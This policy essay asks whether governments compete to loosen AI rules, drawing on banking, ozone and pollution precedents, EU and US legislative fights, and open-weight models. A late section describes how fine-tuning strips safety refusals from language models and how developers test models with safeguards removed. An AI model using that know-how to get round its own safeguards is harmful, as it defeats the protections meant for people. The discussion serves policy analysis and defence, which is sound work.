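Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Governments want safe banks, but capital is expensive, and banks from stricter countries complain that foreign rivals can lend more cheaply. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard. Foreign banks had reason to fear they would have to meet it to expand in New York and London. Japan and the other leading financial countries then joined negotiations that produced the first Basel accord in 1988, which set minimum capital at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

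Governments used the accord to tighten bank capital rules together, which the race-to-the-bottom theory implies they can't do. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson and colleagues, 1999) reports that the average capital ratio at large banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. A recession and pressure from investors may have contributed to the rise.

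Banks then looked for gaps in the rules. Loans aren't tied to a physical site such as a factory or port, and lawyers can write them in many forms. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez show how banks moved $1.3 trillion of assets into separate vehicles while guaranteeing the investors against loss. The banks designed the guarantees so that the rules required little capital to back them. When the crisis came in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses, as they would have if they had kept the assets.

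British bank regulation provides an unusually good measure of arbitrage across borders. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's regulator set a different capital requirement for each British bank and for each foreign bank's British subsidiary, and changed these requirements over time. Branches of foreign banks also lent in Britain, but their home regulators set their capital requirements. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when the British requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more. The branches replaced about a third of the lost lending, so the rule kept most of its effect even though borrowers could find a lender exempt from it in the same city.

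### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the whole planet from ultraviolet light. If only some countries had banned them, factories elsewhere could have taken over production, and the strict countries would have lost the industry and still suffered the damage.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by limiting trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exporting to them from 1993, and they also restricted trade in products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that refused to join would lose more customers and suppliers with every new member. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this created a tipping point. Once enough countries had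 joined, the rest were better off joining too, and members hardly ever had to carry out the threat to restrict trade. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The trade limits were only part of the reason for this success. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch, and chemical companies such as DuPont had substitutes to sell. Both helped make c, the extra cost of the safe product, small.

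Cheating continued after every country joined, because a factory can still break the rules of a member country. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although members had agreed to stop making it by 2010. Air monitors in South Korea and Japan helped other researchers trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Governments could detect the violation without the polluter's cooperation because the gas reached instruments in other countries.

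### Do polluting factories move?

Strict pollution rules for factories are production rules, so they should be the easiest to escape. Economists call a country that attracts dirty industry with lax rules a pollution haven. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the evidence and finds that strict rules move some trade and investment, but the effects are small compared with those of wages, transport and closeness to customers. For most manufacturers, pollution control is a small part of total costs, so it rarely pays to move.

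An average can hide large effects on a few industries. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They estimated that in the 20 industries hardest hit by regulation, it increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the total growth in trade volume. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) helps explain why other studies find so little. The most polluting industries, such as cement and steel, also tend to be the hardest to move, so they stay and bear the cost of regulation. Industries that can move easily respond more to the same rise in costs.

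In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that the air near the American plants became much cleaner, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and Mexican recyclers expanded. Babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants then had worse health at birth than babies born slightly farther away. The rule therefore moved some of the harm to people in Mexico, who had no vote on it.

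### What decided whether firms escaped

The governments that stopped firms from escaping strict rules controlled something the firms needed. Shipowners need European ports, and carmakers need customers in California. A battery recycler could move its work to Mexico because American law regulated the recycling plants but allowed old batteries to be exported. A limit on those exports would have prevented this. Where firms can choose between neighbouring countries, governments also have to act together, because if only one port were strict, ships would use the next one along the coast.

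AI developers depend on a few large markets in much the same way, but they also use their own models internally. A model that a company runs only in its offices abroad never enters those markets, like a tanker that never calls at port. A market-access condition can cover that model only by making the right to sell other models depend on how the company handles all its models, including those it doesn't sell.

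Making different versions of a product for different countries costs less in software than in car manufacturing. A developer can switch a filter on for users in one country and off for everyone else, so a rule about filters will probably affect only that country. As with government purchasing, rules about the security of training systems or tests of the base model are more likely to affect other countries too, although a developer might still release the model elsewhere before the test is finished.

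Officials could detect evasion most easily when they could examine the regulated object, such as a ship's hull in a dock or a gas in the air. They had the most difficulty in banking, where the regulated item was a contract that lawyers could rewrite. A language model is more like the contract than the hull. An inspector can't tell from a chatbot's answers in Paris whether the company is selling a less careful version in Singapore, or how it trained either version.

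The last difference is where the harm occurs. Californians are safer when a company with a dangerous car leaves the state, but if a developer withdraws from Europe rather than secure its model, a criminal elsewhere can still use the model to attack a European hospital. A strict country gains little against that kind of harm by driving careless firms away, so the Montreal Protocol is a better guide than California. Its members used trade restrictions to make staying outside the agreement expensive. The closest equivalent for AI would be for the countries that make advanced chips to refuse to sell them to any country that doesn't enforce the common rules.

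## Are governments competing to be lenient on AI?

AI developers have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions more often than they have left. Governments have loosened some rules anyway, but more because of lobbying at home and fear of foreign rivals than because firms were leaving.

### Threats and departures

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which lawmakers were still drafting. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. It has since opened several offices there and signed the EU's code of practice.

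Companies have, however, released some products late in the EU or withheld them.

| Product | First release | EU release | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents | Privacy law |
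| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable, but its dispute was mainly over using Europeans' posts to train models. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the company to open its devices to rivals. All four cases began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so they can't show how developers respond to safety rules. Three of the four products eventually reached the EU, which suggests the EU market is too valuable to abandon.

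Developers can move training to another country more easily than they can move their customers. In 2025 Getty Images dropped a British copyright claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator, partly because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. To prevent training abroad from becoming a way around EU copyright law, the AI Act's recitals say that a developer selling a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for respecting that law, wherever it trained the model.

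It is harder to tell why developers build data centres abroad. OpenAI has joined large projects in Abu Dhabi and Norway, but electricity and local investment explain those choices at least as well as weak rules do, and Norway follows most EU market law. A clearer case of avoiding a rule concerns air pollution. After a dispute over gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, xAI placed turbines for its next one across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit.

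AI companies have made similar threats to American states. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a strict Californian safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California. If they moved, they would probably still be subject to SB 53 as long as they sold to Californians.

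Small companies may find it easier to leave a state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 over an age-verification law. A frontier developer would lose far more by blocking California than Bluesky did by blocking Mississippi.

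### Has the EU set the world's standard?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread, both because companies would sell some EU-compliant products elsewhere and because other governments would copy some of the rules. They expected the effect on companies to be strongest for "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

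| Forecast in 2022 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some high-risk products will meet EU rules worldwide | Untested, because the EU postponed the duties |
| Developers of general models may also adapt | Some evidence from safety frameworks |
| Other governments will adopt EU-inspired rules | A few have tried, with mixed success |
| The US is unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU | Correct so far |

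The few early measurements show little effect from the EU's AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face and found about 1,500 that explicitly mentioned the Act, or 0.03 per cent. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act in its privacy documents, although developers used terms from the EU's earlier data protection law. Neither result shows that developers are ignoring the Act, because a company can comply without naming it and privacy documents are unlikely to include safety test results.

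The safety frameworks are better evidence. Several American developers expanded theirs as European deadlines approached, and these documents usually cover a model wherever the company sells it. But California's deadline fell in the same period, so the EU's rules may not have caused all of the change.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to it. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*, Canada's bill has since died, Brazil's is still before its legislature, and South Korea has enacted a binding law. Japan chose a law that relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. Colorado passed an EU-style law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the governor asked legislators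 to revise it as soon as he signed it. They later delayed it, and in May 2026 he signed a weaker replacement.

*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) argues that the EU's large market gives it less influence abroad now that governments want their own AI industries and use subsidies and export controls to compete. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (ITIF, 2026) argues that European digital rules still spread to poorer countries and burden local firms. The two views are compatible because many of the rules that spread are older laws on data and online platforms.

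The theory also predicts that companies already complying with EU rules will lobby other governments to adopt the same rules, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* explains. That has mostly not happened in the United States, where the main technology groups have campaigned for lighter rules.

California has influenced other American states more than the EU has. New York and Illinois adopted much the same framework and reporting duties as California, and Utah considered a similar bill. But New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, before the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The new maximum for a first violation matches California's. This looks more like the race to the middle that DeSombre describes in shipping than a race to the bottom.

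### What the EU loosened

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over careless conduct involving AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. It had announced the planned withdrawal on 11 February, the day US Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

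European companies also wanted relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused within days, but in November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, which also exempted machinery and banned apps that create fake nude images, according to AI Law Wiki's *International Legislation*. The resulting Omnibus regulation took effect on 27 July (*MARLA*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

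The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, which was a practical reason for the delay. But the delay rewarded companies that had waited, because they could put off the expense of compliance for at least 16 months, while rivals that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid it. Companies may now expect other deadlines to slip too, which would weaken their incentive to prepare before a law takes effect, and the law depends on that preparation.

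On 22 October 2026 the parties in the European Parliament that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability. Stanciuc reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Such an act would matter for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the new product liability rules don't compensate companies and may not cover products still in testing. Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

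Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. But Axel Voss, a member of the same political group, has criticised weak enforcement of the Act, including against companies that do too little to keep control of their models, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The EU has not postponed its duties for general-purpose models in the same way. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026 and about three weeks later sent developers requests for information. According to Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. So far, the EU has been more lenient on particular uses of AI than on the models that might cause a catastrophe.

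### Washington against the states

In the United States, the strongest pressure for leniency comes from the federal government, which has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The main attempts were as follows:

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It ordered the Justice Department to create a team that would fight state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous".
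- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 4 June a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years.
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules.

None of these attempts was a federal statute that displaced state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But pressure can lead a state to change its law even without legal force. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice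 Department. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The White House also helped stop Utah's HB 286. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It had passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. He plans to bring the bill back. His victory suggests that supporting AI rules did him little harm with Republican voters, though many other issues can affect a primary.

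Preemption doesn't always weaken the rules. The Great American AI Act would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but its own fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the rules for months could have paid far more than under state law. The main loss would have been the states' freedom to respond to new dangers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objecting that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

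The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would exempt laws that protect minors. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed changing this to floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would remain in force. A developer would then have to meet whichever standard was higher. Courts might still have to decide which law was stricter if, for example, one required faster incident reports and the other a better audit.

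Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, so they'll need four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required to end debate. Trump could still veto the bill. At the Washington debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. States may move faster, because the midterm elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

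### One rule or fifty?

The industry's best argument for a national rule is that state laws can conflict. Schruers points out that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to deal with these differences than small ones can.

CCIA's estimate of the savings is less persuasive. Its chief economist calculated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law.

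Fiefia replies that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That could give companies a consistent rule without lowering the standard.

The case for uniform rules is stronger for consumer products than for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois ask the same few companies for similar documents, so a developer can write one framework and adjust it for each state. CSIS found that the strictest state bills have generally failed, which makes a costly conflict between frontier laws less likely.

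### Paying for different rules

A firm that dislikes a rule can try to change it instead of leaving. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $150 million a year, and $50 million of political spending gives it a 20 per cent chance of delaying the rule for two years. The spending would save $60 million on average, $10 million more than it costs. A developer that already meets the proposed standard has the opposite incentive, because the rule would mainly raise its rivals' costs.

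Both kinds of company spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Much of the money went through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two main networks:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight | Light federal regulation |
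| Backers include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

The success rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the most prominent contest, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost his primary, but OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

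Voters' hostility to AI limited the influence of the industry's political spending. Days before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Spending on winning candidates didn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

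These networks accounted for only part of the industry's political spending. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Direct lobbying is cheaper. OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. In Brussels, two campaign groups put the whole digital industry's yearly lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

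Opponents of regulation can stop a bill in either chamber or through a veto, so they don't need to win every election. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### The race with China

American officials often treat a fast-moving domestic AI industry as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that leading American laboratories "are our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). If a rule slows only American developers, Chinese ones can catch up, which weakens that protection.

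The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Safety work costing $150 million would take 0.375 per cent of revenue from a developer with $40 billion in sales, which is unlikely to decide a race between countries. A licence that held back every new model for a year might decide it. Bessent also says that American laboratories have a "substantial lead" and that China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the United States can delay models briefly for testing without losing its lead.

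China also regulates AI. It requires security assessments for public chatbots and, since September 2025, has required companies to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and hidden data in the file. These binding rules impose costs that American developers mostly don't face at home. But the rules mainly control information, so they aren't evidence that China is equally strict about catastrophic risk.

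If the US and China agreed on safety rules, each could regulate with less fear of losing its position. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the US statement uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

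The main result announced from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. China's account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

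At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The published accounts of their talks mention no common safety standard for developers, so a government that fears losing the AI race has little more reason to regulate than it had before September.

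## Do rules aimed at firms reach open-weight and decentralized AI?

A common standard between the United States and China would bind companies, but some AI systems no longer depend on a company. Regulators need somebody to fine, plaintiffs need a defendant with assets, and inspectors need an address. Insurers need customers, and governments need a seller to contract with. In the payoff condition, pF, qL and m are all sums that a firm can gain or lose. All three are close to zero for a hobbyist who alters a free model at home under a false name, so any safety work that costs money leaves the hobbyist worse off.

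The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. Most of these models come from ordinary companies. A government can regulate such a company before it publishes a model, but the government loses most of its influence over the model afterward.

### From the developer to the user

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that cancelled a chip lease in November, publishes the Kimi models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use such models. One of these companies, Anysphere, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 for its product Cursor. The table shows how Kimi K2.5 passed from Moonshot to Cursor.

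| Party | What it controls once the weights are public | Whom the law can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, the developer | Later versions and its own paid service | Chinese authorities can reach it directly, others mainly through its chips, customers and money |
| A host such as Hugging Face | Whether its own copy stays online | A company with assets |
| Anysphere, as fine-tuner | The altered model | A company with assets |
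| Anysphere, as deployer | Filters, permissions, logs and customer accounts | The same company, wherever it sells |
| A programmer, the user | What the agent has to do and which files it can touch | A person, if anyone can identify them |

If Cursor's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to blame, and Anysphere can fix the product. But a criminal could download the same weights, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Moonshot couldn't cut the criminal off, and no deployer would record the conversations. Law therefore reaches accidents in commercial products much better than it reaches deliberate misuse.

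### What lawmakers exempted

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the Product Liability Directive discussed earlier, excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because lawmakers didn't want to burden volunteers who share their work. Posting such software on an open repository doesn't count as selling it, but supplying it for a price does, as does supplying it for personal data used for more than security or compatibility.

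A court could decide that the directive's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover the models that a company like Moonshot gives away. Moonshot also sells access to its models, and the directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge as part of its commercial activity. In addition, the directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, while most open-weight developers keep their training code and data secret.

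The exemption doesn't cover a firm that builds the software into a product. If a French medical company sells a diagnostic tool based on a volunteer's model, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. A firm that substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. These rules give commercial deployers a reason to test free models and choose the safer ones.

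The directive may slightly favour publishing a model's weights over keeping them closed. A developer that can still update its software remains liable for certain defects that appear after release. A developer that has published its weights can't update the copies on other people's machines, so it could argue that it isn't responsible when someone else removes a safeguard. Victims could reply that a model whose safeguards are easy to remove was defective from the start. No court had ruled on this by early December 2026, because the directive did not yet apply to any product.

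The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also exempts open-model developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there, which leaves regulators without a local contact for them.

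To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must let everyone use, change and redistribute the model and not charge for it, though it may forbid dangerous uses (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025)). Models that pose systemic risk lose both exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that openness alone doesn't sufficiently reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

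The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model discussed earlier, used about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of that. This estimate uses the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter for each training token (a piece of text), with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold, but it would have to make the case for each one.

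Fine-tuners mostly escape the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission presumes that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that few current modifications are expected to reach the one-third threshold. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computation. The Commission can judge individual cases differently, and it could reasonably argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards creates a new systemic risk.

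The American state laws treat open and closed models alike, but Llama 3.1 405B falls below their threshold of 10^26 operations. PolicyRisk notes that fine-tuning counts towards California's total. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that a developer above the compute threshold but without $500 million in revenue has only lighter reporting duties. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

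Under the General Services Administration's contract clause, a contractor needn't apply foreign-control rules to a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and data. A model with only its weights published gets no exception, FedScoop reports. The exception gives developers a small reward for disclosing how they trained a model. That disclosure helps buyers look for hidden flaws, but it doesn't stop third parties from misusing the model.

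### How far behind are open models, and who uses them?

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The true gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

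The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 set a record for open models but remained far behind the leading American models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

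Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American companies are trying to catch up. Amazon has just released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

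Estimates of which models people use depend heavily on what one counts. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories supplied 73 per cent of all tokens on the service and American ones 19 per cent. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most people do. American models had 81 per cent of AI app downloads in the third quarter. Neither the OpenRouter figures nor the download figures include companies that run open models on their own machines.

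Price is a large part of the appeal. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The bank Revolut says it cut coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Safety rules can explain very little of this difference, since safety work takes less than half a per cent of sales in the running example. Weakening the rules for American developers would therefore win back few customers who left over price.

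### What a lag of a few months buys

Suppose a closed developer trains a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and the law requires the developer to limit access to that ability. If open models trail by four months, anyone can have the same ability four months later. The rule still helps if software companies use those months to fix the flaws. But it can't permanently keep criminals from getting the ability, and a shorter lag gives defenders less time.

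A rule that delays closed models works differently. If open developers make progress independently, their lag behind closed developers shrinks by the length of the delay. A six-week delay would reduce a four-month lag to two and a half months. A six-month licensing review would let open developers reach the same capability two months before closed ones, so the world would gain only four months. If open developers instead rely on closed models, for example by training on their answers, the review delays them too, so the lag stays the same and the world gains all six months. Open developers do some of both, so the true gain probably lies in between.

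Governments also make open models commercially fitter when they use their power over closed ones abruptly. In June, a Commerce Department export order required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and advertised its borderless access (Lawfare). GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute, as it was one of the models that AISI found to be months behind in hacking ability. But companies that had just lost a closed model had a new reason to prefer one that no government could switch off.

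Fixed computing thresholds also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10^25 by early 2029, and the state laws would no longer cover a developer that trained it.

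### Do safeguards survive release?

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training by someone else can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that a small amount of further training removed much of this behaviour from both an open model and a closed one. Even harmless training data weakened it somewhat. A company that adapts a model for customer service could make it less safe by accident, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible for testing the result.

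Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that developers shouldn't leave out safeguards merely because somebody might remove them, since fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. That is a fair point about careless users, but the publisher of an open model can't refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close the customer's account, as a closed developer can. Some developers also build in only minimal safeguards. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block hacking tasks even in the unaltered model.

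A developer can make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models were much more resistant than models with ordinary safeguards to later attempts to teach them the subject, and they kept their general abilities. They could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt. Knowledge of hacking may be harder to filter out, because a model that writes good software necessarily learns much of what an attacker needs.

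Regulators could require developers to test an open model as a criminal would use it, with its safeguards removed. Ordinary safety tests of open models mostly measure safeguards that won't last. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI ran this test on its own model and by its own standards, so an outside check would be more convincing.

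### Training without a single data centre

Even a rule on publishing model weights has to be enforced against a developer. Decentralized training could make the developer harder to find, because it spreads the training of one model across machines in many places, which are linked by ordinary networks and may have many owners.

Training usually takes place in one building because the machines have to exchange so much data. Each machine processes different text, calculates how the parameters should change, and averages those changes with the others' after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at four bytes each, one exchange is about 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If a step takes 20 seconds of computing, the machines are idle 94 per cent of the time.

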